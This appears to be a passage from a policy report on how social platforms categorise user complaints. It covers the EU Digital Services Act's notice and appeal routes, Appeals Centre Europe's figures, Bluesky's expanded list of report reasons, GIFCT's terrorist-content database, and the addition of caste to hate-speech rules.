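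Indicator examined the forms but did not test whether platforms removed anything, so its findings don't show whether X would still ignore the nudity reports. They do mean that the 2024 results no longer describe the choices available on X. *Reporting Revenge Porn* (De Angeli, Falduti and colleagues, 2021) had similarly examined reporting procedures five years earlier.

A legal duty can also push platforms to remove too much. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that the short deadline, the threat of large fines and the protection for mistaken removals all encourage platforms to "just remove it". She worried that people would use the law against sex workers who had consented to their images, and against trans people. Meta's objection to third-party reports is similar, but here the risk comes from a category with strong legal backing.

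### Cases outside sexual imagery

The deepfake cases could be unusual, since sexual images attract special rules. In 2026 a different complaint became common enough for reporters and researchers to notice: men were secretly filming women with smart glasses and posting the videos online.

The University of Sydney (2026) describes a study of hundreds of such videos linked to "pick-up artist" communities. The men approach women and try to get their phone numbers or Instagram names, then post the encounter for attention. The researchers call the practice "ambient capture". Some of the women were at work, at the gym or on the beach.

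Privacy and harassment are the obvious neighbouring categories, but neither fits exactly. A privacy reviewer might look for an address, a phone number or a private place, while a harassment reviewer might look for insults or persistence. Both might find nothing wrong with a friendly two-minute conversation on a public beach, even though the woman did not know she was appearing, unpaid, in somebody's video. Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Fortune (2026) that what people expect in public does not match their concerns about privacy. People are less likely to notice someone filming with glasses than someone holding up a phone.

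Evidence is a problem here too. The glasses have a light that is supposed to show when they are recording, but none of the women who spoke to CNN had seen it flash. It may also be hard to tell from the video whether a woman didn't know about the camera or didn't mind it.

One of them, Anne-Marie, an events organiser from Britain, found that a man had filmed her on holiday in Malta and uploaded the videos. Police in both countries told her they could do nothing. She reported the video to Instagram and TikTok, which both eventually took it down. CNN mentions the platforms' privacy rules in this context, so a neighbouring category may well have been enough to get the video removed.

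According to Bitdefender's summary of a BBC investigation, a woman filmed at a London shopping centre also received a reply offering to remove her video as a "paid service". That offer might have moved her case towards extortion, a category with a different test. TikTok banned the account, and Meta removed reposted copies of the video. The police opened an investigation but could not take it further with the information they had.

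These two women's stories reached the press, so they are weak evidence of how often such complaints succeed. 404 Media reported that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has since said the platform would start removing harassing content of this kind. If Instagram treats the videos as harassment, its reviewers may focus more on how the man behaved than on whether the woman knew about the camera.

In another case from 2026, an account that claimed to be a news outlet had posted an AI-generated video of damaged buildings in the Israeli city of Haifa during the 2025 conflict between Israel and Iran. According to AInauten's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs new rules for AI-generated content* (2026), somebody in the Philippines ran the account, and the video drew more than 700,000 views. SentiSense's *Meta's Oversight Board Demands Better AI-Content Moderation Policy* (2026) reports that the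 Board ruled on 10 March that Meta had failed to label the video. The Board wanted a rule for AI-generated content separate from the misinformation policy.

A reviewer applying a misinformation rule presumably has to establish that a claim is false, and perhaps that it could cause harm, which is difficult during a war. Under a rule about AI-generated content, the reviewer could label the video after establishing only how it was made.

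A single category for "AI-generated content" would put complaints that need different remedies in the same queue. A label would have helped people who believed the buildings in Haifa were real, but it would have done very little for the woman in the Instagram video, whose complaint called for removal. The Board rejected labelling in her case because the harm came from people sharing and watching the video, whether or not they knew it was fake.

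## Who can take up a complaint after the platform has closed it?

A person whose complaint a platform has closed can usually appeal to the platform, and sometimes to an outside body. Most people who hear these appeals check whether the platform applied its own rules correctly. They can help if nobody read the complaint, or if a reviewer used the wrong rule. If no rule covers the complaint, the platform was right by that standard to close it, so an appeal will normally fail.

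### Appeals inside the platform

In the Instagram deepfake case, Meta let the user appeal, but nobody looked at the appeal. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users a firmer right. Husovec (2024), in *Fair Moderation Process*, explains that Article 20 covers online platforms with at least 50 employees or €10 million in turnover. They must accept appeals free of charge for six months after a decision, whether from the person who posted the content or from someone whose notice about it failed. Users can also appeal a failure to act. Qualified staff must oversee the answer, and the platform must give reasons. Meta's practice of closing appeals left unread for 48 hours would be hard to reconcile with these rules.

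An Article 20 appeal still needs a law or platform rule that the content breaks. The user also needs a way to explain the problem, which Facebook and Instagram apparently didn't provide for a long time. The European Commission preliminarily found that the two platforms' appeal tools did not let users give explanations, according to Politis' *Commission Warns Of Possible DSA Sanctions After Findings On Meta And TikTok*. Without an explanation, appealing an unusual complaint would be nearly useless, because the new reviewer would see the same post and category as the first. Meta has since agreed to add a text box and let users attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*.

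Policy specialists sit above the ordinary reviewers and can compare a post with several policies at once. A user generally can't send a complaint to them directly. A moderator who thinks it deserves a closer look, or an outside organisation with contacts at the company, has to escalate it.

### Organisations with a direct line

Some organisations can report content to a platform through a separate channel. Meta calls the ones it works with "trusted partners". Meta told the Oversight Board that their reports can count as evidence of non-consent, so the friend who reported the Instagram video might have succeeded by persuading a trusted partner to report it.

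The DSA has a public version of this arrangement. Under Article 22, a national regulator can name an organisation a "trusted flagger" if it has expertise in a kind of illegal content, is independent of the platforms and reports accurately. Platforms must handle its notices first. The regulator can withdraw the status if the organisation makes too many mistakes. Husovec considers this better than the older system, which treated careful and careless notices alike and gave people more reason to send many notices than good ones.

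A trusted flagger gets priority only for illegal content within its designated area of expertise, so one that specialises in hate speech has no special standing on other harms. A harm that nobody has yet named is unlikely to have a flagger. Husovec points out that German organisations are unlikely to look for hate speech in Slovak, so each country needs its own flaggers for each area. Platforms may give the same priority to reports of breaches of their own terms, but the DSA doesn't require it.

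In Britain, members of the public can ask SWGfL's Report Harmful Content service for help. It escalated about 260 cases to platforms in 2025, 20% of its total, and the platforms removed 83% of that content. Staff presumably chose cases in which they thought the platform had misapplied a rule, so the removal rate for an average complaint would be lower. Most of the escalated cases involved harassment, bullying, adult content or animal abuse, which are all familiar categories.

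The service is open to people other than the victim, and in 20% of its cases someone such as a parent, carer or colleague reported on another person's behalf. But it handled 32% fewer cases than in 2024 because it was short of money. It also could not escalate complaints that came from outside the UK, concerned platforms it didn't cover or involved harms outside its remit.

Journalists can write about a wrong that no rule mentions, and its novelty may even make them more interested. Press coverage drew attention to the women filmed through smart glasses, and Instagram later said it would act against such videos. Most people who approach a journalist presumably hear nothing back, though nobody seems to count them.

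### The Oversight Board and the EU's dispute bodies

A Facebook or Instagram user whose appeal to Meta has failed can ask the Oversight Board to take the case, even if the person harmed is someone else. The Board can also recommend new rules and reporting options, which makes it unusually useful for a complaint that fits no category, provided that the Board selects the case and Meta accepts the recommendation.

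Article 21 of the DSA created a different kind of outside review, open to users of any platform large enough to fall under Article 20. National regulators certify independent dispute bodies, and a user can take a case to one without appealing to the platform first. The body may charge the user a small fee, which the platform must refund if the user wins. The refund is meant to make mistakes slightly expensive for the platform. Husovec thinks the Oversight Board would be unlikely to qualify, because Meta funds it and appointed some of its members.

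Dispute bodies have to apply the platform's own rules and any relevant law. They can't write new rules. Husovec argues that they may be able to set aside a platform rule that conflicts with the DSA's principles of fairness. This could help someone whose post a platform removed under an unfair rule, but not someone who wants a post taken down when no rule prohibits it.

The platform doesn't have to obey the dispute body's decision, but it must "engage, in good faith" with the body. Husovec reads this as allowing a platform to reject individual decisions but not to ignore them systematically without justification. He notes that other commentators think good faith requires only that the platform take part.

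Appeals Centre Europe is a certified dispute body that covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, found 12,400 of them eligible and issued 10,285 decisions, which took 65 days on average.

About 72% of those decisions (7,378) were "default decisions" in the user's favour, which the Centre made without reviewing any content because the platform had failed to send it. Most of these cases were about suspended accounts. In the 2,907 cases where the Centre reviewed the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

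An earlier edition, Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025), said that more than three-quarters of the Centre's first 1,500 or so decisions had overturned the platform's decision. That figure presumably includes default decisions. The newer figure would be 88% if counted the same way, but most of those cases would have gone against the platform only because it hadn't sent a file.

For people who complain about somebody else's post, the most useful figures are those for content that platforms left up. The Centre disagreed with the platform in 63% of these cases after review, but the results varied a lot between policy areas:

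| Policy area | Cases reviewed | Centre disagreed with the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 45 | 80% |
| Violence and crime | 183 | 75% |
| Hate speech | 1,433 | 70% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 18 | 61% |
| Harassment and bullying | 79 | 37% |
| Misinformation | 310 | 31% |
| Restricted goods and services | 19 | 0% |

Three organisations that work on hate speech and know the platforms' rules well sent more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases, so these percentages are not the platforms' error rates. Harassment cases did much worse, perhaps because a reviewer needs to know more about the people involved. That would be bad for people with unusual complaints, since harassment is one of the categories they are most likely to fall back on.

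The Centre can correct a complaint filed under the wrong rule. In March 2026 the non-profit International Media Support reported a TikTok video under the misinformation policy. The video showed a newsreader with an artificial voiceover about Russian missiles. The Centre decided that the video broke TikTok's policy on AI-generated content and should come down. TikTok had not removed it by mid-April.

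The Centre couldn't do the same for the woman who complained about the false tributes to her brother. It doesn't accept disputes about impersonation, so it would turn her away if it classed her complaint as one. It also excludes disputes about illegal content, so she couldn't rely on a national law. If the Centre accepted the case and found that the account broke no rule, it would have to agree with the platform.

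The Centre also wouldn't say in its decision that a rule was missing, because it doesn't include general observations about policy in its decisions. It does pass on patterns in other ways. In March 2026 it gave EU officials examples of disputes for a report on systemic risks, but these were about hate speech, which every large platform already bans.

Winning a case may not change much either. The Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on cases from the three hate-speech organisations, and it knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out.

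### What EU law requires a platform to consider

Article 16 of the DSA requires every hosting service, from a social network to a web host, to let anyone report content they consider illegal. Husovec explains that illegal content means anything that doesn't comply with EU law or with a member state's law, whatever its subject, as long as the national law doesn't itself violate EU law. It can also include behaviour, such as stalking. This definition covers far more than any menu of harms could.

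The form has to make it possible to send a notice with four parts:

- an explanation of why the content is illegal
- its location, normally a web address
- the sender's name and contact details, except in reports of certain sexual offences against children
- a statement that the sender believes the notice is accurate

Husovec writes that a form which stops people from explaining their reasons or providing evidence is incompatible with Article 16. So it seems that a platform must consider a free-text explanation of why a particular post is illegal, even if no option on the menu matches.

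Under the DSA, the platform must confirm that it received the notice, make a decision and tell the sender how to appeal, but it does not have to remove anything. The legislators considered requiring removal but decided against it because they feared that platforms would remove lawful posts to be safe. Platforms still have a reason to remove illegal posts, because a platform can lose its protection from liability for a post if a notice makes it clear "without a detailed legal examination" that the post is illegal.

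If a member state has a law protecting the memory of the dead, the bereaved woman could report the false tributes under it, and the platform would have to consider her reasons. It would probably still leave the account up, because it can't easily find out whether the stranger knew her brother. Husovec gives the similar example of a restaurant review whose truth the two sides dispute.

The duties are much weaker if a user reports a breach of the platform's own terms. Husovec says this was deliberate, because the legislators didn't want the law to encourage the removal of lawful content such as nudity.

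| | Reported as illegal | Reported as a breach of terms |
|---|---|---|
| Must the platform offer a way to report it? | Yes, to anyone | No |
| How must it decide? | In a timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective way | Diligently, objectively and proportionately when it enforces its terms, but with no duty to be timely |
| Does Article 16 require an answer to the sender? | Yes | No |
| Can the platform become liable if it does nothing? | Yes, if the illegality is clear | Not for breaking its own terms alone |

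When someone complains that something is cruel but neither illegal nor against the platform's rules, the platform has no violation to rule on. When a complaint does allege something illegal, much depends on how the platform distinguishes reports of illegal content from reports of rule violations.

### When the menu decides which law applies

On most large platforms, the option a user picks on the reporting form determines who can take up the complaint after the platform has closed it. In Verfassungsblog's *Follow Me to Unregulated Waters!* (2024), Daniel Holznagel describes TikTok's form as it was in May 2024. A user who pressed "report" saw a list of reasons, most of them taken from TikTok's own rules. "Report illegal content" was also on the list, but on some phones the user had to scroll down to find it.

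A TikTok user who chose "Hate and harassment" could submit the report almost immediately. One who chose "Report illegal content" had to name a legal jurisdiction, write an explanation, sign with their legal name and confirm that the report was accurate. TikTok warned of consequences for unfounded reports only on the illegal-content form. Holznagel suspects that platforms prefer reports about their own terms because these cost less to handle and bring less oversight. He says Facebook, Instagram and X had similar problems, and thinks LinkedIn was worse and YouTube and Pinterest were better.

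Holznagel argues that a form may invite people to give these details but may not require them. More importantly, he argues that the option a user clicks doesn't settle what kind of report it is. Article 16 defines a notice by what the sender considers illegal, so he thinks the test should be how a neutral observer would understand the report. His example is a user who first picks "Report illegal content", is frightened off by the questions, goes back and picks "Hate and harassment". TikTok would treat this as a report of a terms violation, but Holznagel thinks it may still legally be a notice of illegal content.

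This argument is convincing when the report contains free text. If someone files a report under "harassment" and writes that the post breaks a court order, the platform can hardly claim not to know that the user considers it illegal. The argument is less convincing when the user only clicks "Hate and harassment", which could just as well mean that the post breaks TikTok's rules. Platforms also have to publish separate figures for notices of illegal content, so they need some way to count them. They could ask all users, after they choose a reason, whether they think the content is illegal.

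In Ireland, where many large platforms have their EU headquarters, people who have a problem with a platform's response can contact Coimisiún na Meán, the media regulator. Its contact centre gives advice and can pass an issue to the regulator's complaints team. SCL's *Coimisiún na Meán reviews online platforms' compliance with Digital Services Act* (2024) reports that one in three of the digital-services complaints the regulator received concerned difficulty in reporting illegal content.

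On 2 December 2025, Coimisiún na Meán (2025) opened formal investigations into TikTok and LinkedIn. It suspected that their reporting forms could lead people to believe they were reporting illegal content when they were reporting a breach of the platform's terms. The regulator can fine a company up to 6% of its turnover or accept a binding promise to change. It said several other platforms had already made significant changes to their forms after it contacted them.

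The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024, and in October 2025 it reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram made reporting illegal content too difficult. SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* mentions unnecessary steps and "dark patterns", designs that confuse or discourage users. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made a set of Meta's promises legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out.

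The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) reports that users will be able to reach Meta's form for reporting illegal content in two clicks, instead of 11 to 20. Meta will separate the form clearly from reports of violations of its own terms, fill in some details automatically and drop messages that suggested seeing a lawyer first. Users will be able to choose from common categories, such as fraud, scams and illegal goods, instead of giving a legal explanation.

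This should make it much easier to report a scam without knowing which law it breaks. For less common complaints, the effect depends on what Meta does with people who can't find a suitable category. The old form was a nuisance, but it asked for an explanation, so they could at least describe the problem. They lose nothing if the new form has a text box that anyone can use. If it makes everyone choose a common category and leaves no room to explain, it will have the same fault as the forms for breaches of terms, and Husovec's reading of Article 16 would be an argument against it.

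A regulator can therefore help even when it can't rule on the complaint itself. Someone who can't get a platform to consider an unusual illegal post can complain to the regulator about the platform's reporting form. In 2019, Germany's Federal Office of Justice used a similar power under a law that predated the DSA to fine Facebook €2 million, partly because its reporting form was "too hidden".

### Laws that set a deadline

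Lawmakers can also create a separate route for complaints about a particular harm. The US Take It Down Act does this for intimate images shared without consent. According to the Oversight Board, the Act makes publishing such an image a crime and gives platforms 48 hours from notification to act. The UK has also set a 48-hour limit for these images, and India gives platforms 24 hours after a complaint.

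US law gives the person in the picture considerably more help than the DSA does. The DSA requires a "timely" decision but doesn't specify a number of hours, and it leaves the duty to remove content to other laws. US law sets a deadline and defines the category of image itself, so a victim doesn't have to show that the image breaks one of the platform's policies.

A short deadline is easier to defend for a narrow category than for illegal content in general. Husovec writes that France tried to require platforms to remove obviously illegal content within 24 hours, under threat of criminal penalties. Its constitutional court struck the law down in 2020 because of the risk to free expression. Members of the European Parliament later proposed a 24-hour limit for the DSA, but it was dropped during the negotiations. Even representatives of the creative industries, who would normally want quick action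 against piracy, argued against fixed limits.

Lawmakers have to notice a harm and define it before they can set a deadline for removal. The Take It Down Act would not help the women filmed through smart glasses, because a video of a woman being asked for her phone number on a beach is not an intimate image. They would have to go back to the platform's own rules on privacy or harassment.

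## How have harm categories been revised?

Like lawmakers, platforms have to notice and define a harm before they can give it a category. They then have to change their reporting form, their instructions to reviewers and their software, but they often make only some of these changes.

### The steps of a revision

Suppose a platform decides to add a category for the false tributes to the dead. A full revision would have eight steps:

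1. **Signal:** Someone notices the harm. It might be a moderator who has seen four such accounts in a month, or a journalist.
2. **Examples:** Staff look for similar cases, including harmless ones, such as a memorial page that an old school friend runs.
3. **Definition:** Policy staff write down what counts, perhaps "inventing a personal relationship with someone who has died".
4. **Reviewer guidance:** They explain what evidence a reviewer needs, and what to do if the family and the stranger disagree.
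5. **Form option:** Designers add a reason that a bereaved sister would recognise, and an administrator assigns it to a queue.
6. **Labelled data:** Reviewers go through the examples and mark which ones fit the definition.
7. **Retraining:** Engineers train the classifier on the new label and check that it hasn't become worse at spotting impersonation.
8. **Remapping:** Someone decides what to do with old reports of false tributes filed under "impersonation" or "other".

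Some of these steps depend on each other. Writing guidance and labelling examples both require a definition, and retraining requires the labelled examples. Otherwise, a company can do almost any of the steps without doing the rest. It can add an option to the form without writing a rule, to see how many people choose it. If it writes a rule but doesn't change the form, complaints will keep arriving under other reasons. If its model takes the written policy as input, the company can skip retraining, but it still needs some labelled examples to check the results.

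Remapping is probably the easiest step to skip, because it causes no trouble until someone tries to compare two years' figures. In August 2025, a small labelling service on Bluesky renamed several labels because of patterns its moderators had noticed in their daily work, and said it would apply the new names to older posts too (shadowbanner.bsky.social, 2025, *Shadowbanner Label Updates*). A pure renaming is simple, since each old label has exactly one new name, but if a service splits one label into three, somebody has to read the old posts again.

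### Bluesky's move from 6 reasons to 39

Bluesky began rewriting its guidelines in March 2025 and received more than 14,000 submissions from users. The new guidelines took effect in October, and the company announced the longer form on 19 November. Bluesky explained that the network had grown to 40 million users and now had to meet legal requirements in several regions.

On the old form, people with child-safety complaints chose "Illegal and Urgent", which Bluesky said "captured many unrelated issues". The new form has five child-safety reasons instead.

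Bluesky took several of the eight steps at different times. It rewrote its definitions in October, changed its reporting form and the way it tracked violations in November, and later remapped old reports for its annual figures. It said it was not changing what it enforced.

The new option "Unlabeled Adult Content" drew 83,270 reports in six weeks, or about 14,000 a week. The old form already had a place for these complaints. The documentation company Mintlify, in a guide to both sets of reasons, describes the old sexual-content reason as covering "unwanted or mislabeled sexual content". All sexual-content reports in 2025 averaged about 26,000 a week, but reports of every kind became less common during the year, so the weekly number had probably fallen well below that average by November. There is little sign in these figures that the new option brought in many extra complaints.

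The new form separated complaints about missing labels from more serious ones. Bluesky also counted 7,520 reports of intimate images shared without consent, 6,120 of sexual abuse content and 2,020 of deepfakes. If those figures cover the same six weeks, reports of unlabelled adult content outnumbered the three serious categories combined by more than five to one. On the old form, all of these reports could have arrived under the same reason, and a moderator looking for intimate images shared without consent would have had to open many reports of ordinary pornography first.

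The count also seems to have influenced Bluesky's plan to make changes in 2026 that encourage people to label adult content accurately. A new form option can therefore lead to a change in the product even if no rule changes.

### Converting reports between the two lists

Bluesky's app converts new report reasons into old ones for moderation services that accept only the old list. AT Protocol's *Creating a Labeler* explains that a service that declares no list accepts every reason, including any Bluesky adds later.

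The app's code also contains a conversion in the opposite direction, from old reasons to new ones. The two don't match:

| Old reason | New reasons that become this old one | What the old reason becomes on the new list |
|---|---|---|
| Violation of laws or rules | 21, covering violence, child safety, self-harm and rule-breaking | Other rule-breaking |
| Sexual content | 6, including deepfakes and intimate images | Unlabeled adult content |
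| Rude behaviour | 5, including hate speech and doxxing | Other harassment |
| Misleading | 5, including scams and impersonation | Other misleading content |
| Spam | 1 | Spam |
| Other | 1 | Other |

More than half of the new reasons become "violation". To a service that accepts only the old list, a report of animal cruelty looks the same as one about an eating disorder or a banned user who has come back, though the service still receives any free text the user wrote. Reports under four of the 21 reasons go only to Bluesky's own moderators.

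Converting a report to the old list and then back to the new one preserves only 6 of the 39 reasons. A deepfake report comes back as a complaint about unlabelled adult content, which suggests that the poster forgot to add a tag. Bluesky has no reason to convert its own reports twice, but a researcher who combined data from older and newer services could easily do so without noticing.

The second conversion might also affect the 83,270 figure. Mintlify's guide tells developers to replace the old sexual-content reason with the one for unlabelled sexual content. If Bluesky treated reports from older versions of its app the same way, some of those 83,270 people had chosen only "sexual content". Bluesky doesn't explain how it counted them.

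Converting new reasons into old ones is safer for comparisons over time because it requires no guessing about what a user meant. Bluesky could continue the old series by adding up the 21 new reasons that convert to "violation". In its figures for 2025, it instead put old reports into new categories.

Adding up the new reasons isn't exact either, because people choose differently when the options change. Someone who received a threatening reply might have reported it as rude behaviour on the old form. On the new one, they might choose "threats", which is in the violence group and converts to "violation". Reports of rudeness would then fall and reports of violations would rise, even if nobody's behaviour had changed. Bluesky could measure this effect by showing the old form to a small random group of users for a few weeks and comparing their choices with everyone else's.

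### Intimate images shared without consent

In 2014, hundreds of private photos of celebrities, allegedly stolen, spread across Reddit and other sites. *Reddit tackles 'revenge porn' and celebrity nudes* (van der Nagel and Meese, 2015) describes Reddit's ban on sharing naked photos without the subject's consent as partly a response to the leak. The ban took effect on 10 March 2015, and Twitter introduced a similar one a day later. California had already passed a law in 2013 against posting such images, according to The Express Tribune's *Twitter latest to ban 'revenge porn'* (2015).

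Twitter put its new rule against revenge porn in two places without giving it a category of its own. Techdirt's *Twitter Alters Its Rules To Tackle Revenge Porn* (2015) shows that the company listed intimate photos among private information, next to credit card numbers and home addresses. Quartz's *Twitter is taking a stand against “revenge porn”* reports that the company also put the ban in its policy on abusive behaviour. Both places make some sense, since the harm involves privacy as well as abuse.

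A ban didn't always come with an easy way to complain. Motherboard reported that people who found their pictures on Reddit had to email a contact address. Twitter was better placed because it had recently made abusive tweets easier to report (Rayman, 2015, *Twitter bans ‘revenge porn’*). In October 2017 Twitter announced stricter rules after criticism of how it had handled such images. *Twitter Wants to Crack Down on Revenge Porn* (Vanian, 2017) mentions explicit photos of a celebrity's former girlfriend that had stayed up for 30 minutes that summer.

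The forms were still inconsistent when De Angeli and colleagues examined 45 platforms in 2021. Only 24 let people report a particular image or video:

- Seven had an option that named the problem.
- Nine offered only a broader one, such as nudity, or in one case a choice between "offensive", "copyright" and "other".
- Eight relied on a text box.

The 45 included pornographic sites and some that existed to share such images, so these numbers are weak evidence about mainstream social networks as a group. The steps for reporting an image on individual sites are more informative. On Twitter, the user had to say that a tweet was abusive or harmful, then that it included private information, and then choose "hacked materials". Twitter had put the rule under private information six years earlier, and its ordinary menu still sent people there. A woman whose former partner posted a picture she had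 once sent him would be unlikely to think of it as hacked. Twitter also had a separate page for reporting these images, which she could have used if she found it.

### Terrorist material after Christchurch

Several technology companies founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which runs a shared database of hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint. To hash a picture, the software shrinks it, turns it grey and converts it into a string of 256 bits, so that similar pictures get similar strings. When one member removes a terrorist video, it can share the hash, and the others can look for copies on their own services without exchanging the video or any user data.

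The companies needed a definition of terrorism that they could all accept, and no international one existed. GIFCT (2021), in a report on widening the database, explains that they settled for material from organisations on a United Nations sanctions list, in practice al-Qaeda, the Taliban, Islamic State and similar groups. A far-right gunman acting alone was not on the list, so his videos didn't qualify.

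On 15 March 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and his video and manifesto spread widely online. GIFCT made an exception to its rule and opened a separate section of the database for this attack. In April it created a procedure for future attacks, which it could use only if the attack was real, someone had recorded or livestreamed it, the footage showed murder or attempted murder, and the footage was spreading on members' platforms or seemed certain to.

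These conditions fit the Christchurch attack very well but the next attacks less reliably. Later in 2019 a man killed 23 people at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, after posting a manifesto that cited the Christchurch one as an inspiration. By July 2021 GIFCT had activated the procedure only twice, for attacks in Halle, Germany, and Glendale, Arizona. El Paso presumably did not qualify because the gunman left a text and no video.

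The database couldn't hold the Christchurch manifesto either. It accepted only images and videos, and manifestos usually circulate as PDF files, so a better definition of terrorism wouldn't have been enough without a technical change.

In February 2021, GIFCT began a wider revision (GIFCT, 2021). It reviewed how its members handled extremist material, asked outside experts for proposals, consulted civil society groups and drew on a human rights assessment. The consultants who carried out the assessment found a widespread view that the narrow scope reflected bias, because it concentrated on Islamist material and neglected white supremacist material. GIFCT also interviewed every member about what its systems could handle.

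That July, 28 months after Christchurch, GIFCT announced three additions. Digital Watch's *Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism expands its database* lists them as attackers' manifestos, publications with a terrorist organisation's branding, and links to terrorist content that the group Tech Against Terrorism had identified. GIFCT planned to add them over the next few months, according to ASIS International's *Tech Counterterrorism Organization Expands Focus to Include Ethnonationalists, Domestic Extremists*.

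This was slow, considering that the perpetrator of the 2011 attacks in Norway had released a 1,518-page manifesto ten years earlier. But there was some reason for caution, because a bad definition in a shared database could affect every company that uses it. GIFCT limits this risk by letting each member decide what to do with a match under its own rules and record any disagreement with a hash. Adding a category to the database therefore doesn't mean that every member will remove the material.

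### Caste in Facebook's and Twitter's rules

Caste is a hereditary social hierarchy, and Dalits, at the bottom of it, face heavy discrimination in India. *Online caste-hate speech* (Kain, Narayan et al., 2021) traces when platforms added caste to the characteristics that their hate-speech rules protect, alongside race, religion and gender. Facebook added it on 31 August 2018, 12 years after entering the Indian market.

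Twitter added caste to its hate-speech policy in January 2020, about two years after the policy first appeared in a web archive in December 2017. Measuring the delay from 2013, when Twitter set up its Indian company, would be a little unfair. Twitter's separate ban on dehumanising slurs dates from October 2018 and did not include caste until December 2020. YouTube's policy already mentioned caste in the earliest archived copy, from November 2019.

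Facebook's reporting form was slower to change than its rule. In 2019, almost a year after the rule changed, the campaign group Equality Labs published a study of Facebook in India. Its director, Thenmozhi Soundararajan, criticised the company for "not including the ability to report casteist hate speech", according to BuzzFeed News' *A Human Rights Group Spent A Year Reporting Hundreds Of Posts*. But Kumar explains in *Caste-based hate speech moderation on Facebook (Meta) and Twitter (X)* that Equality Labs had come across several versions of the reporting menu, one of which included "social caste", though the group couldn't get that version to appear again.

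Kain and colleagues found that Facebook's hate-speech options included "social caste" by 2021. They couldn't tell when Facebook had added it, because the company keeps a public log of changes to its rules but not to its forms. They also pointed out that Facebook must now have figures on how often people report casteist hate speech, though its transparency reports gave only a total for all hate speech.

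In August 2021, Twitter's form still had the old list, which left out caste. When Kumar checked it later, after the company had become X, caste appeared only in the description of dehumanisation, not in those of slurs, incitement or hateful imagery. Instagram and YouTube offered a general option for hateful content. That may be better for someone reporting a casteist insult than a list that names race and gender but not caste, because such a list could suggest that the insult is allowed.

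Newer platforms can repeat the same omission. The News Minute reports that Equality Labs has also asked Bluesky to add caste as a protected category, as Facebook, Twitter and TikTok had already done. People can report a casteist post under the hate speech option on Bluesky's form, but without caste in the policy, moderators have less basis for judging the report.

### What prompted the changes

| Change | What preceded it | When the new rule or category arrived | What was still missing |
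|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's 39 reasons | Laws in several regions and a review of the guidelines | November 2025, eight months after the review began | Support from services that accept only old reasons |
| Intimate images on Reddit and Twitter | A leak of celebrity photos and public criticism | March 2015, the year after the leak | A clear option on Twitter's ordinary menu in 2021 |
| Attackers' manifestos at GIFCT | The Christchurch attack, then a human rights assessment | July 2021, 28 months after the attack | Agreement among members on what to remove |
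| Caste on Facebook | No documented trigger, though campaigners were active around that time | August 2018, 12 years after Facebook entered India | A dependable option on the form in 2019 |

Public events brought the quickest but narrowest responses. GIFCT added a category on the day of the Christchurch attack, but it covered only that attack. Laws and campaigns took longer to bring change. Kain and colleagues don't explain why Facebook finally added caste in 2018, so crediting the campaigners would be a guess.

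Report data doesn't seem to have prompted any of the four changes, although Bluesky had clearly noticed that one of its old options was a jumble. Reports did prompt some smaller changes. Facebook's photo form came from engineers reading reports, and Bluesky introduced its automatic check on reported lists in April 2025 because more people were using list names to abuse others. Neither company needed a new rule to make these changes.

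These cases may understate how often report data matters, because journalists write about celebrity leaks and terrorist attacks, while a company that reads its "other" reports and adds a category may never say why. Still, if the people affected by a problem have no fame, legal right or organised campaign, their complaint probably depends on somebody inside the company noticing it, as the false tributes would. The Oversight Board's request for an option on AI-generated sexualised impersonation had much more publicity, and Meta is still assessing whether it is feasible.

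### What a longer list costs

Platforms can add categories to fill gaps in the list, but each new option makes the menu longer for everyone else. Shim and Jhaver's experiment also found no improvement in how fair people thought the form was when it included subcategories.

Longer lists also produce more overlaps. Suppose an automated account pretends to be a well-known investor and messages people about a fake scheme. Mintlify's list of Bluesky's reasons includes bots, impersonation, spam and scams, and all four fit. If 400 people report the account and divide evenly among these reasons, each category shows only 100 of the reports. These four reasons are in the same group, but someone reporting a threat against a teenager could choose a reason under violence, child safety or harassment, and the choice might change which team receives the report.

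Each category also has less data. Bluesky counted about 5,500 self-harm reports, which it says were spread fairly evenly over five specific types, so each type received about 1,100. The old form had no self-harm option, so most of these reports probably arrived in the last six weeks of the year, at about 180 a week for each type. Even if every report were independent, a weekly count of 180 would typically vary by about 13 by chance, and by 27 or more in about one week in twenty. A real 10% rise in eating disorder reports, or 18 a week, could easily go unnoticed for a while.

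Mistakes also matter more in small categories. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Bluesky received 600,000 other reports in those six weeks and users filed one in a thousand of them under "eating disorders" by accident. Those 600 mistakes would make up more than half of the 1,100 reports in that category, but they would barely change the total of 2.49 million spam reports.

Even a taxonomy with only a few labels can divide content unevenly. In July 2021, GIFCT's database held about 320,000 items, of which 77.2% were labeled as glorifying terrorist acts and 0.1%, or about 320 items, as an imminent, credible threat. A classifier trained on them would have very few examples of the category in which a quick response matters most.

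A platform can avoid some of these problems by keeping the list on the form short and giving moderators a longer one. The woman who reports the false tributes could pick a broad reason and describe the problem, and a moderator could then record it under a more specific category. That category would contain fewer accidental reports. But this would take more of the moderator's time, and it wouldn't improve routing, because the report would reach a queue before anyone chose the specific category.

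### Categories that platforms merged or removed

Bluesky's revision removed categories as well as adding them. Spam used to be one of the six main reasons and is now a type of misleading content. Bluesky argues that spam manipulates the site and erodes trust. That's reasonable, but someone tired of seeing the same advertisement may not consider it misleading.

Bluesky removed "Illegal and Urgent" from the form. The replacement categories are much more precise, but none of them lets a user say that a problem is urgent. Bluesky gives priority to child-safety reports, so how urgently it treats a report now depends partly on the category. A user with an urgent problem that fits no category has to rely on a moderator reading the free text soon.

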